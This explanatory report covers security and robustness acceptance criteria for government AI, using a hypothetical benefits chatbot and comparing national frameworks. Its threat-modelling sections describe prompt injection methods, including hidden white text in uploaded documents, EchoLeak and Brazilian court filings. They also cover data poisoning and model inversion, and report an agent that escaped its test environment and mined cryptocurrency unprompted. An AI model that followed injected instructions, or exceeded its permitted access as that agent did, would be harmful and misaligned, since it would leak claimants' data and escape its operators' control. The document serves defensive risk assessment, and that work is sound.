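# Security and robustness risks in government AI systems and the criteria for accepting a system

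## What security, robustness and acceptance criteria mean in government AI

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer enquiries, read documents, flag suspicious applications and help officials decide cases. Before such a system goes into service, someone in the organisation has to judge whether it is secure and robust enough to use. Security means protecting an AI system, its data and connected systems against deliberate attack or misuse. Robustness means the system's ability to keep working as intended when its inputs are unusual, degraded, changed or hostile. Both come in degrees, so the people responsible need acceptance criteria, which are specific, verifiable conditions under which a potential harm counts as adequately controlled. A system that misses a criterion may still go into service, but only after someone has assessed the consequences of the shortfall and signed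 off on the decision.

### An example: the benefits assistant

The benefits assistant is a hypothetical chatbot on the website of a government department that pays benefits. Claimants sign in to ask when a payment is due, what counts as income or how to challenge a decision. The assistant reads the question, the department's published guidance and any document the claimant uploads, such as a payslip, a tenancy agreement or a doctor's letter. It can also look up claim records, which hold addresses, bank details, health conditions and the names of other people in the household. It cannot change a record or award a payment. The department did not build the language model that produces the assistant's text. A supplier runs the model and charges for its use.

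A chatbot can cause harm just by reading records and answering questions. A claimant who gets the wrong deadline can lose the right to appeal, and someone who has fled a violent partner could be in danger if the chatbot gave out their address. People who never used the chatbot can also be harmed, because a claim record includes details about partners, children and landlords.

### Where security and robustness meet and part

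Suppose a thief buys a caseworker's password and copies claim records in bulk. The assistant's security has failed, but its robustness has not, because it still answers every question correctly.

Suppose a change in the law opens a benefit to self-employed people. They upload invoices and bank statements, but the department had tested the assistant on payslips, and it starts to misstate their income. No one has attacked the system. Researchers call this a distribution shift, meaning that the cases a system meets in use differ from those its developers trained or tested it on. NCSC-IE's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, includes a real case. The American property company Zillow relied on a model to price the homes it bought, the market moved in ways the model's historical data did not predict, and in 2021 the company closed the programme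 with losses of around $300 million. The case involved no attacker, so its inclusion in a cyber security document suggests that practitioners separate security and robustness only loosely.

Security and robustness overlap when the input is malicious. For example, someone might upload a tenancy agreement containing white text on a white background that instructs the model to fetch another person's record. This is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in a model's input so that it departs from its intended task. If the attack works, it is a security failure because private data has leaked, and also a robustness failure because an unusual document changed what the system does.

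Official texts distinguish robustness from security in different ways. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) covers resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in one paragraph and resilience to unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities in another. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret this as a division by cause, with unintentional disturbances under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" more broadly and add "adversarial" when the disturbance is deliberate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) applies that adversarial sense to Article 15. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has separate categories for technical robustness and security, and puts prompt injection under security.

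Whether anyone tests for the attack matters more than whether it is classed as a security or a robustness problem. If a department makes its data scientists responsible for robustness and its cyber team responsible for security, each team may assume that the other is testing for attacks like the doctored tenancy agreement. Security and robustness measures can also conflict. If the department set the assistant to reject any document with unusual formatting, it would block some hidden instructions but also turn away a claimant whose only copy of a letter is crumpled and badly photographed. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US framework now under revision, offers a useful way to handle this conflict. It says a robust system need not perform perfectly in an unexpected setting, but should behave there in ways that minimise harm to people. An assistant would meet that standard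 if it reported that it could not read the letter and passed the claimant to a human adviser.

A tester still can't do much with the word "robust" on its own. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the word has a definite meaning only once someone has stated which aspect of performance must hold steady, and against what. The paper suggests that a filter that selects safe videos for children should err towards leaving harmless ones out, while a shop may accept false alarms from a shoplifter detector as long as it catches most thieves. For the benefits assistant, giving the right deadline despite a blurred photograph is one kind of robustness and ignoring hidden instructions is another, so each needs its own evidence.

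The AI Act requires "an appropriate level" of robustness but sets no threshold. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, most of the technical standards that should supply the detail were still under development in October 2026, so for now a public body has to write much of it itself.

### Risk before and after controls

Inherent risk is the risk before anyone applies controls. For the benefits assistant, an example is the risk that the chatbot will open any claim record for anyone who asks. A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of a risk. The department could limit each lookup to the signed-in claimant's own record and train a team to spot and correct wrong answers before a deadline passes. Residual risk is the risk that remains with controls in place. Assessors should make clear whether they are reporting inherent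 or residual risk, according to NC State University's summary of British government risk guidance. An official who reads only "low risk" cannot tell how much that rating depends on a login check that could fail.

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation has said it is willing to accept. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK Government's guidance for its departments, makes the board responsible for setting it. The guidance also states that "Public Sector organisations cannot be risk averse and be successful". That seems right here, because keeping the assistant switched off leaves claimants waiting on the telephone, which also harms some of them.

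Appetite statements tend to be vague, though. The UK Government toolkit gives sample wording for five levels, from "averse" to "eager", and acknowledges that defining appetite is the hardest part of the exercise. For security, the "cautious" sample accepts limited risks in support of business needs. The "open" sample, which is meant to be more permissive, reads "cautious acceptance" of the same risks. The toolkit tells departments to replace these samples with their own, but two careful officials could read both and disagree about which one the benefits assistant satisfies, and no test could settle the disagreement.

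An acceptance criterion is an observable requirement, for instance that an uploaded document must not cause the assistant to reveal another person's record. When a system meets the criterion, the organisation has found that it controls that harm to a standard agreed beforehand as adequate, though some risk remains.

### What is particular to government

A claimant who distrusts a department's chatbot cannot take the claim to another department, as a shopper could go to another retailer, and may have no savings to live on while the department corrects its mistake. This weakens the case for transferring risk to users, which might be acceptable in other settings. Among its suggestions for inaccurate systems, the UK Government toolkit includes telling end users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk and must verify them, which it classes as transferring the risk. A civil servant using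 a drafting tool could reasonably accept those terms, but a claimant who asks the assistant because the rules are hard to follow cannot check its answer against them.

Government decisions also carry legal force. A ruling on a claim can stop somebody's income or create a debt, and it stands until someone overturns it. The assistant makes no such rulings, but claimants will act on its answers, and the correct legal deadline may still apply to them even if the assistant gave the wrong one.

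People must give public bodies medical and financial details to receive some benefits. NCSC-IE counts citizen data, alongside classified information, among the main assets at risk when public bodies adopt AI, and warns that a poorly implemented system can accidentally expose this data to unauthorised users.

Public bodies buy most of their AI systems, or build them on a model that a supplier controls. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) warns of "black box" products, whose inner workings the buyer cannot readily explain. It advises buyers to consider asking for proof of performance testing throughout the system's life, and to consider whether the vendor could support a review after an incident. It also acknowledges that a bought component's benefits may have to be weighed against the difficulty of assuring it,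 and says the balance depends on the use case and the buyer's tolerance. That is fair, but it leaves the burden with the department, which, unlike the supplier, has a duty to decide claimants' cases correctly.

Finally, outsiders can ask for reasons. British departments must either state in their annual governance statement that they comply with the UK Government's main risk principles or explain why they departed from them. Central departments must also publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making, as the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* notes (UK Government, 2025). If an auditor asks why the department thought the benefits assistant was safe, a criterion the department wrote before the test, presented with the result, is a much better answer than the supplier's assurance, even if the assistant failed the test.

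### Why ordinary software acceptance does not carry over whole

When a department buys a payroll system, it lists what the software must do, testers try each function, and a manager approves a particular version. This method works because the same input gives the same output and the approved version is the one that runs. Part of this method also works for the benefits assistant. Conventional code outside the language model can limit lookups to the signed-in claimant, and a tester can check as usual that the code refuses all other claim numbers.

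The model itself is harder to test. Language models usually choose words partly by chance, so the assistant may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. One good answer is therefore weak evidence, and testers have to ask the same question many times. Officials also cannot list every correct response in advance, because claimants can type anything, in any language, about circumstances that no official foresaw. The department can specify what must never happen and what a good answer contains, and test the rest by sampling.

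The UK Government playbook states that people cannot review a chatbot's replies in real time, so it calls for human control at other stages. These controls are full testing before launch, regular checks of the live tool, and a way for users to report a problem and prompt a human review.

The product can also change after sign-off. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, suspended its Tessa chatbot after a move to a generative AI system led it to produce harmful responses about dieting. NCSC-IE attributes this to insufficient testing and risk assessment after the update. The supplier of the benefits assistant's model could make a comparable change without changing anything the department owns, and might not tell the department unless the contract requires notice. In Zillow's case, the market changed rather than the model.

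The UK Government toolkit concludes that AI systems have no "final version" to validate against. A more workable reading is that an official accepts a stated configuration for a stated use, and that the acceptance lapses when either changes in a way that matters, because a literal reading would make acceptance impossible. The Australian Government framework supports the more workable reading, since it expects agencies to consider re-evaluating risks after any significant change.

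### Who takes part

The project team builds or configures the system and drafts the criteria. It needs both engineers and people who know the benefit rules, because a data scientist may not realise that one wrong date can cause somebody to lose an appeal. The security team works out how an attacker could get in and watches for attempts once the system is live. The supplier provides the model, evidence from its own tests and, under a good contract, warning of changes. It knows more about the model than anyone else involved, but it also has a commercial interest in the sale.

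An independent reviewer tests a system they did not build. The UK Government toolkit recommends this separation to guard against groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a project because of what it has already cost. The toolkit also allows one person to hold several roles in the risk team. This is probably unavoidable in a small public body, and it does little harm if the builder is not also the tester. The main difficulty may be finding a second set of experts. In NCSC-IE's survey of Irish public bodies, six of the twelve respondents named a lack of access to skilled staff as a challenge. Twelve responses are too few to represent a whole public sector, but such a shortage would affect independent review the most.

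The last participant is the official who accepts the risk. Risk acceptance is a named official's recorded decision to run a system with its residual risk. In Britain this may fall to the project's senior responsible owner, while the accounting officer (the permanent head, in a central department) decides how the whole organisation responds to risk. Engineers and testers advise on the decision, but they should not end up making it by default because the launch date has arrived and nobody senior has looked at the results.

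### From requirement to record

For the benefits assistant, the requirement is that the department must keep claim records from people who have no right to see them. The project team turns this into the criterion that an uploaded document must not cause the assistant to reveal another person's record. The independent reviewer tests this by repeatedly uploading documents that contain hidden instructions. If any succeed, the project and security teams work out the risk exposure, meaning the likelihood and size of the harm the department faces from the system at that time. A named official then decides whether to fix the assistant, restrict what it can do, accept the risk or stop. The department records the decision, the evidence and the reasons so that an auditor, or a claimant whose address was leaked, can learn who knew about the weakness and why they went ahead.

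## Finding which requirements apply and how strict they are

Before the department can write acceptance criteria for the benefits assistant, it must know which rules apply and how strict they are. Governments usually have an official rate the proposed use, and the rating determines how much testing, review and sign-off is required. A rating that is too low can be hard to correct later, because the people who would have noticed the mistake may never see the system.

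### Grading the use

American federal agencies apply a yes-or-no test set out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget numbered M-25-21. AI counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must then follow seven minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment with comments from an independent reviewer, and access to human review for people affected by a decision. A use can be high-impact even with human oversight, but a tool that plays only a minor part in a decision can fall outside the definition.

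The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The entry on benefits covers people's ability to apply, decisions about eligibility, fraud detection, and control of access to the IT systems people use to claim. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must give the agency's chief AI officer written reasons, and the agency must publish a summary of them.

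The benefits assistant would be a borderline case. An agency could argue that it isn't high-impact because it decides nothing, and caseworkers base their decisions on the claim file, whatever the chatbot told the claimant. But someone wrongly told that their savings disqualify them may never apply, and showing a claim record to the wrong person arguably has a significant effect on privacy. It is safer to treat the assistant as high-impact, and a careful department would want most of the practices this requires anyway.

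Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. This exemption makes sense for a trial with staff or invented claims, but less sense for one with real claimants, who lose just as much from a wrong deadline as they would after launch.

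Australian federal agencies rate the risk instead. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), an agency first checks whether the use is in scope. The benefits assistant would be in scope because the public would use it without human review of its answers and it would handle personal data. An assessing officer then rates the likelihood and consequence of harm in each of several risk categories, and the highest risk rating becomes the rating for the whole use. A medium risk to privacy would therefore make the assistant a medium-risk use, even if every other risk were low.

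If every rating is low, the officer may recommend that the agency accept the risks without further assessment. If any rating is medium or above, the agency must complete a full assessment, change the scope or function until the ratings are low, or drop the project. Changing the scope can reduce risk with little effort. Without the record lookup, for instance, the assistant would have no claim records to leak, though it could still give someone the wrong deadline.

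The scoring is the weak point. The guidance tells officers to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree, which helps, but they still have to agree on a starting point. The Australian tool's version of inherent risk already accounts for existing baseline controls. When two officers assess the same chatbot, one who counts the department's login check as a baseline control will rate the risk of a leak lower than one who doesn't.

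New South Wales's own framework rates a public-facing chatbot high risk. The benefits assistant could therefore be high risk for a state agency in Sydney and medium risk for a federal agency in Canberra, while an agency in Washington might argue that the assistant needs no special treatment. The grades are better read as decisions about how much evidence to require than as measurements of danger.

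Britain has a more detailed scheme, but its status is doubtful. The Central Digital and Data Office's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference operating model on the office's website, sorts uses into four tiers from R1 (low) to R4 (critical). The assistant could fall into either of the top two tiers. R3 includes advice to citizens "with real consequence", which describes the assistant well, but R4 includes uses that affect vulnerable groups, and many claimants are vulnerable. R3 calls for red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker) and prompt-injection tests, while R4 calls for an independent penetration test and continuous monitoring.

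The operating model describes its deployment rules as mandatory and centrally endorsed. However, CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, the web page that lists the model among its resources, is marked as an alpha version, "not an official GOV.UK page", and subject to change. The model also reads like a draft in places. One passage labels the tiers from "Minimal" to "Eager", which are terms for risk appetite, so it appears to accept the most risk for the most dangerous uses. The AI Risk Management Toolkit, which the UK Government published officially in September 2026, has a firmer status but describes itself only as a "starting point". A British department can reasonably use the R1 to R4 tiers, as long as it records that it chose them and doesn't tell an auditor that government policy required them.

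### What the European security standard asks for

A grade determines how much scrutiny a system gets, but it doesn't describe a secure system. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) attempts to do so. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. A European standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, so a department that wants its supplier to follow EN 304 223 should put it in the contract.

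The standard has 13 principles in five phases:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats<br>2. Design for security as well as function and performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
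| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected parties |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Keep up with updates and patches<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Each principle contains numbered provisions for particular parties. A "system operator" puts an AI system into service or maintains it, and a "developer" creates or adapts one. The department is clearly an operator. If it also writes the assistant's instructions and connects the assistant to the claims database, it is arguably also a developer, with duties such as keeping an audit trail. A contract that names only the supplier as the developer could leave some of those duties unassigned.

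ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a claim of conformity doesn't show that the recommendations were followed. Operators "shall" test a system before deployment, with support from developers. Operators and developers "should" use independent security testers with relevant skills, and developers "should" share their own test findings with operators. A department could therefore conform after testing the assistant with its own project team, without ever seeing the supplier's results. Under a stricter provision, operators and developers "shall" re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so a department can't rely on the supplier's claims alone.

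Provision 5.1.2-2 is the closest to the benefits assistant's main risks. Under it, developers and operators "shall" ensure that a system can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. This covers both the tenancy agreement with hidden instructions and the crumpled letter, so a department can't comply by looking at security alone. The requirement is impossible to meet literally, because no one can show that a language model will withstand every attack. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after organisations apply controls. "Withstand" therefore has to mean less than resisting every attack, but the provision doesn't specify how much resistance is enough.

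Provision 5.1.2-6 is easier to test. When an AI system connects to other systems, it must have only the permissions it needs to function, and someone must assess the risk of granting them. The benefits assistant needs to read only the signed-in claimant's record, and perhaps not all of it. For example, it doesn't need a doctor's letter or a former partner's address to answer a question about a payment date. An engineer can check each permission against a list of tasks and get the same answer every time. The limit also holds if the model follows hidden instructions, because the assistant still can't retrieve data it has no permission to read.

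EN 304 223 refers to a companion document, ETSI TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against its provisions. It cites the document only as a useful reference, so an organisation can conform to the standard without using it. Anyone planning to name TS 104 216 in a contract should first check its publication status and current version in ETSI's catalogue. An assessment of conformity can be only as exact as the provisions it covers, and a supplier's certificate would not show how often an attack using a doctored document succeeds.

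### The EU AI Act and its unfinished standards

Article 15 of the AI Act is law, so it has more force than EN 304 223, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also address the kinds of attack that Article 15 names, such as poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

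The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating whether people are eligible for public benefits. The benefits assistant explains rules without judging claims, so it may fall outside the list. But a small change, such as letting the assistant tell claimants whether they qualify, would make it much harder to argue that the system does not evaluate eligibility.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for benefits eligibility, from 2 December 2027.

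Missing standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, its system is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. They missed both dates. The European Parliament reports that only one standard had appeared by October 2026. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, so a department can't use it to judge how well a chatbot resists attack. EN 304 223 is also a European standard, but it isn't harmonised under the Act, so following it brings no presumption of compliance.

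The cybersecurity standard meant to support Article 15, prEN 18282, is still a draft. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a notice from Germany's national standards body, DIN, shows that the draft was published in May 2026 and open for public comment until 15 July. According to the draft's scope statement, which DIN also publishes, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal. That would improve on the term "appropriate", although much will depend on who sets the goal.

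The first edition may also have known faults. CEN and CENELEC (2025) explain that, to speed up AI standards, a draft can skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well, with the comments held for the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. If prEN 18282 takes that route, a department that relies on the first edition should also read the comments, because they will show where the standard may still need work.

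### Two approvals in the United States

An American agency would need two approvals to run the benefits assistant as a high-impact system. The older one is the authorisation to operate, in which a senior official accepts the security and privacy risks of running an information system. Federal information systems need this authorisation whether or not they contain AI. The newer one is AI risk acceptance under M-25-21, in which an official accepts the risks of a particular high-impact use. The Office of Management and Budget says the AI process is separate from the authorisation and does not replace it, so a system can have one approval without the other.

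The two approvals also cover different harms. M-25-21 addresses risks to the outcome of a decision or action, such as inaccuracy, unfairness or unlawfulness. Deliberate manipulation counts if it distorts the output. Its definition of risk excludes risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that agencies use to train models or feed into them.

This split can leave two officials responsible for harms from the same weakness, and each may think the other has dealt with it. For example, the hidden text in the doctored tenancy agreement could make the assistant state the wrong deadline, which falls under AI risk acceptance. It could also make the assistant reveal another claimant's address, which falls mainly under the authorisation to operate because the lookup fed the address into the model.

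M-25-21 narrows the gap, because impact assessments must consider privacy and agencies should update their authorisation process, as necessary, to suit AI. But the official who authorised the claims database may have done so years before anyone connected a chatbot to it. The agency should give both officials the same test results and ask each to state which harms their approval covers.

NIST, the US standards agency, is developing guidance that would help with the authorisation. Federal agencies choose security controls for their systems from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system, so agencies don't each have to work out which controls matter for a chatbot, for example. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, NIST plans five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers.

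NIST has made slow progress on the overlays. It issued a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive systems in January 2026. The project page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists no full public draft of any overlay. It also lists no outline of the overlay for generative assistants, which the benefits assistant would need. For now, an agency has to adapt the general catalogue on its own.

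The project's odd title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and according to NIST, federal bodies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. NIST has not changed its earlier publications, so anyone searching for American requirements should try both terms.

M-25-21 appears to be unamended as of December 2026. The new vocabulary probably doesn't change what it covers either, because the memorandum takes its definition of AI from a 2018 statute, which an executive order cannot amend. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices. The memorandum's rules on signatures, waivers, monitoring and shutting down noncompliant AI are also in force.

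### Standards without a pass mark

None of these texts sets a limit on how many doctored documents may succeed before the benefits assistant is too insecure to launch. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. M-25-21 requires testing but does not set a required score, and it requires agencies to have a plan for stopping high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level". Under EN 304 223, operators weigh cost and other considerations to choose controls in line with their own "corporate risk tolerance". The Digital Transformation Agency advises Australian agencies to consider setting measurable acceptance criteria but leaves the choice of measurements to them.

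Any single limit on successful attacks would be needlessly strict for some systems or dangerously loose for others. A chatbot that gives out library opening hours has almost nothing to leak, while the benefits assistant can reach bank details and the addresses of people in hiding. Attacks also change faster than standards bodies can revise a number. A system that blocks 99 per cent of the prompt injections known in January may block a far smaller share of those devised by June. A fixed test with a fixed pass mark would also tempt suppliers to train their models on the test. The Office of Management and Budget advises agencies to check that vendors are not relying directly on test data to train their systems.

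The public body that wants to launch a system also decides what is "appropriate", so two bodies can follow the same standard and protect people very differently. Suppose two departments run similar benefits assistants. Both assess the threats, limit permissions, test before launch and choose controls in line with their risk tolerance. One launches when one doctored document in a thousand extracts another person's record, and the other launches when one in ten does. Both could plausibly claim to follow EN 304 223, and a claimant probably cannot find out which department runs the weaker system.

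Vague standards can also delay useful systems. CDDO says the most common failure in British departments is not deploying AI at all, because nobody is sure what "good enough" looks like. It gives no figures, but an official might understandably hesitate to approve a system when no one can say what standard it must meet.

The British operating model sets numerical thresholds. An R3 service must answer at least 92 per cent of test questions correctly, make unsupported claims on no more than 2 per cent of representative prompts, and correctly refuse at least 95 per cent of unsafe or out-of-scope requests. The gap in accuracy between protected groups may not exceed five percentage points. Departments may set stricter limits, but they need a central board's approval for looser ones.

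At 92 per cent accuracy, the benefits assistant could get 800 of every 10,000 answers wrong, and the figure doesn't distinguish a wrong office address from a wrong appeal deadline. The score also depends on the test questions, so two departments that both report 92 per cent may have measured different things. A system that fails people in complicated situations can easily pass a test filled with simple queries about payment dates.

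A numerical limit would be most useful for security, but the operating model requires only that a department not accept an "unmitigated" risk of prompt injection or data theft. It sets no limit on the share of attacks that may succeed, so a department that had installed one weak filter could say it had mitigated the risk.

A universal pass mark for language models therefore seems premature, because it would mean little until public bodies ran comparable tests. But some requirements can already be absolute. For instance, departments have no good reason to differ in how strictly their conventional code blocks requests for other claimants' records.

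Where protection depends on the model's own behaviour, governments could require each public body to set a limit on the rate of successful attacks before testing, and to publish the limit, the result and a summary of the method. Some details would have to stay private so that attackers couldn't use them. If one department accepted one successful attack in ten and another accepted only one in a thousand, the first would have to explain the difference, though publication wouldn't make every department equally safe.

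## Identifying how the system can be attacked or fail

With so few fixed limits, the department has to work out for itself how the benefits assistant could cause harm. The UK Government toolkit advises teams to list as many scenarios as they can, however unlikely, and to involve lawyers, benefits specialists and users as well as engineers. Brainstorming alone leaves gaps, so security teams usually start with threat modelling, in which they list what needs protecting, map how data moves through the system, and ask who might attack it and why. The department should then use the same map to ask what could fail without an attacker.

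### Mapping the benefits assistant

The claim records are the obvious asset. NCSC-IE also tells public bodies to consider access controls, infrastructure, AI agents, working processes and suppliers. Going through that list helps a team identify assets it might forget, such as the account the assistant uses to read the claims database. The store of published guidance is another, because one altered page could mislead everyone who asks about that topic. The conversation logs matter too, since they contain whatever claimants type about their health and families.

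The team then maps the routes data takes. A claimant's question and any uploaded document go to the chat application. The application adds the department's instructions, relevant passages of guidance and the result of any record lookup, and sends everything to the supplier's model. The reply comes back the same way, and the department and the supplier may each keep a copy. For every route, the team asks who can put something into it and who can see what comes out. Only the department can write the instructions, but any claimant can write a question, and almost anyone could have written an uploaded document such as a tenancy agreement.

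Attackers differ in what they want and how often they need to succeed. A criminal gang wants thousands of bank details. A violent former partner wants one address, may know enough about the victim to get into their account, and needs the assistant to reveal it only once. A caseworker with a grudge already has access, and a claimant may want a favourable answer in writing to use in a dispute. NCSC-IE adds state-backed hackers, and its definition of insider threats includes staff who use unauthorised AI tools without meaning any harm.

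NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), a companion set of guidelines, includes a worked example of a public chatbot, similar to the benefits assistant, that answers questions about entitlements. Its threat model covers people flooding the website with requests, people trying to extract internal documents through the public chat, and the route by which new documents enter the system. But the fictional Irish department avoids the hardest problem by keeping live case files and personal data out of the chatbot. A department that copied this threat model for the benefits assistant would have to add the record lookup and the claimants' uploads, which are probably the assistant's two most dangerous features.

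### Instructions in questions and documents

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. NCSC-IE gives the example of a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal the hidden instructions that governed its behaviour. If the department had put nothing secret in the benefits assistant's instructions, a similar leak would do little damage by itself, but it could help an attacker work out how to get around them.

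In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or an uploaded file. According to NCSC-IE, direct and indirect injection both work because models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious content in the data they process. A language model receives commands and data together as text, whereas an ordinary program keeps them separate. In 2025 researchers found an attack called EchoLeak against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails. An attacker only had to send an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an unrelated question, it could send private information to the attacker without the user clicking on anything.

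The Irish guidelines warn that a model processes everything in an uploaded file, including tracked changes and hidden text. They advise staff to inspect a document's full contents before uploading it. That is reasonable for officials, but claimants can't be expected to search a letter for white text on a white background. The person uploading a document may also be unaware of an attack. For example, a landlord could hide an instruction in a tenancy agreement to make the assistant misstate the tenant's entitlements when the tenant uploads it.

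People have already tried this on government systems. In a case reported in May 2026, a labour judge in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, penalised two lawyers whose claim contained a hidden command in white text. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), a newsletter from the Brazilian law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, reports that the judge set a joint penalty of 10 per cent of the claim's value. According to Marques in *Prompt injection*, Galileu, an AI tool that labour courts across Brazil use to help draft rulings, detected the command.

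Accounts differ on whose AI the command was meant to manipulate. *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), by the American law firm Mintz, describes it as an attempt to manipulate the court's AI. Elias, Matias Advogados report that it told any AI tool to prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. The employer's lawyers write the defence, so the command may have been better suited to attacking their software than the judge's. This matters for the benefits assistant because an uploaded document can remain on file after the conversation ends. A command in a tenancy agreement could have no effect on the chatbot but later mislead a tool that summarises claim files for caseworkers, so the data-flow map should show everywhere the department stores and reuses each document.

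Besides the Pará case, Galileu detected a hidden prompt from a lawyer in Bahia, according to the OECD AI incident database entry *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). Another OECD entry, *Lawyers Use Prompt Injection to Manipulate Judicial AI Systems in Brazil* (2026), describes sanctions and criminal investigations over filings to the state court of Minas Gerais. CIJMG's official technical note, *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), warns judges in that state about hidden prompts as a new form of procedural fraud.

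These attacks were all caught, so they can't be used to estimate how many others went unnoticed or worked. They are better evidence about motive, because the people responsible were lawyers with a stake in an ordinary dispute, and many people who send documents to a benefits department have a similar stake.

### Attacks on data, models and suppliers

In data poisoning, an attacker changes the data a model learns from so that it learns something false or misbehaves when it meets a particular signal. In 2016, Twitter users flooded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with abuse. Tay learned from its conversations, and within a day it was producing offensive posts and Microsoft took it offline. Poisoning that relies on a hidden signal is harder to detect, because the model behaves normally until the signal arrives.

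The department doesn't train the benefits assistant's model, so the weak point on the department's side is the guidance store. Anyone who can edit a page there can change the answer for every claimant who asks about that rule. The Irish guidelines recommend that only authorised owners add documents, that someone review each addition, and that the system keep a log nobody can alter.

An input can also fool a model without giving it any instructions. Small changes to an image or file can make a model misclassify it, and altered numbers or formatting can make document-reading software extract the wrong figures. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, a security framework from the American non-profit MITRE, acknowledge that carefully crafted inputs are difficult to prevent and suggest human spot checks. A fraudster would gain little by giving a doctored payslip to the benefits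 assistant, which awards no money, but would gain much more by fooling a model that chooses which claims to investigate.

Attackers may also try to recover the data a model learned from. In model inversion, they query the model many times and use the answers to reconstruct training examples or infer facts about the people in them. Kressel and colleagues suggest that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner should treat the model itself as sensitive. The benefits assistant doesn't learn from the records it reads during a conversation, so this risk is low unless the department trains the model on old claims or the supplier trains it on the chats. A contract can forbid the supplier from doing so, but settings can change. In another of the Irish examples, a department checks every month that an update has not switched training back on.

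A compromised supplier could undo a department's careful work. In 2025 hackers attributed to the Lazarus Group, which NCSC-IE describes as state-aligned, published malicious software packages. They also posed as recruiters and set developers coding tasks that required those packages. A department that writes no code could still inherit such a package from its supplier. A list of every component helps the department find out whether it has been affected. But Kressel and colleagues note that few organisations use such lists, and that a trusted supplier may not know it has been compromised.

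### Permissions the system does not need

The damage from any of these attacks depends heavily on what the AI system can access. "Excessive agency" is the security term for giving it more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. NCSC-IE imagines a tax authority whose AI agents can issue refunds. A criminal takes control of them, switches off the fraud checks and sends out false refunds in large numbers.

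An agent can also misuse its access without an attacker. NCSC-IE describes a 2025 case in which developers found that an experimental agent had got out of its test environment through insecure connections and begun mining cryptocurrency unprompted.

If the model supplied the claim number for each lookup, the benefits assistant would have too much access, because a malicious instruction could make it retrieve any record. The conventional code that limits lookups should therefore take the number from the claimant's login.

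Even then, a former partner who once made a joint claim might be able to sign in legitimately and find the other claimant's new address on the old record, unless the lookup also leaves out fields that aren't needed to answer the question.

### Failures with no attacker

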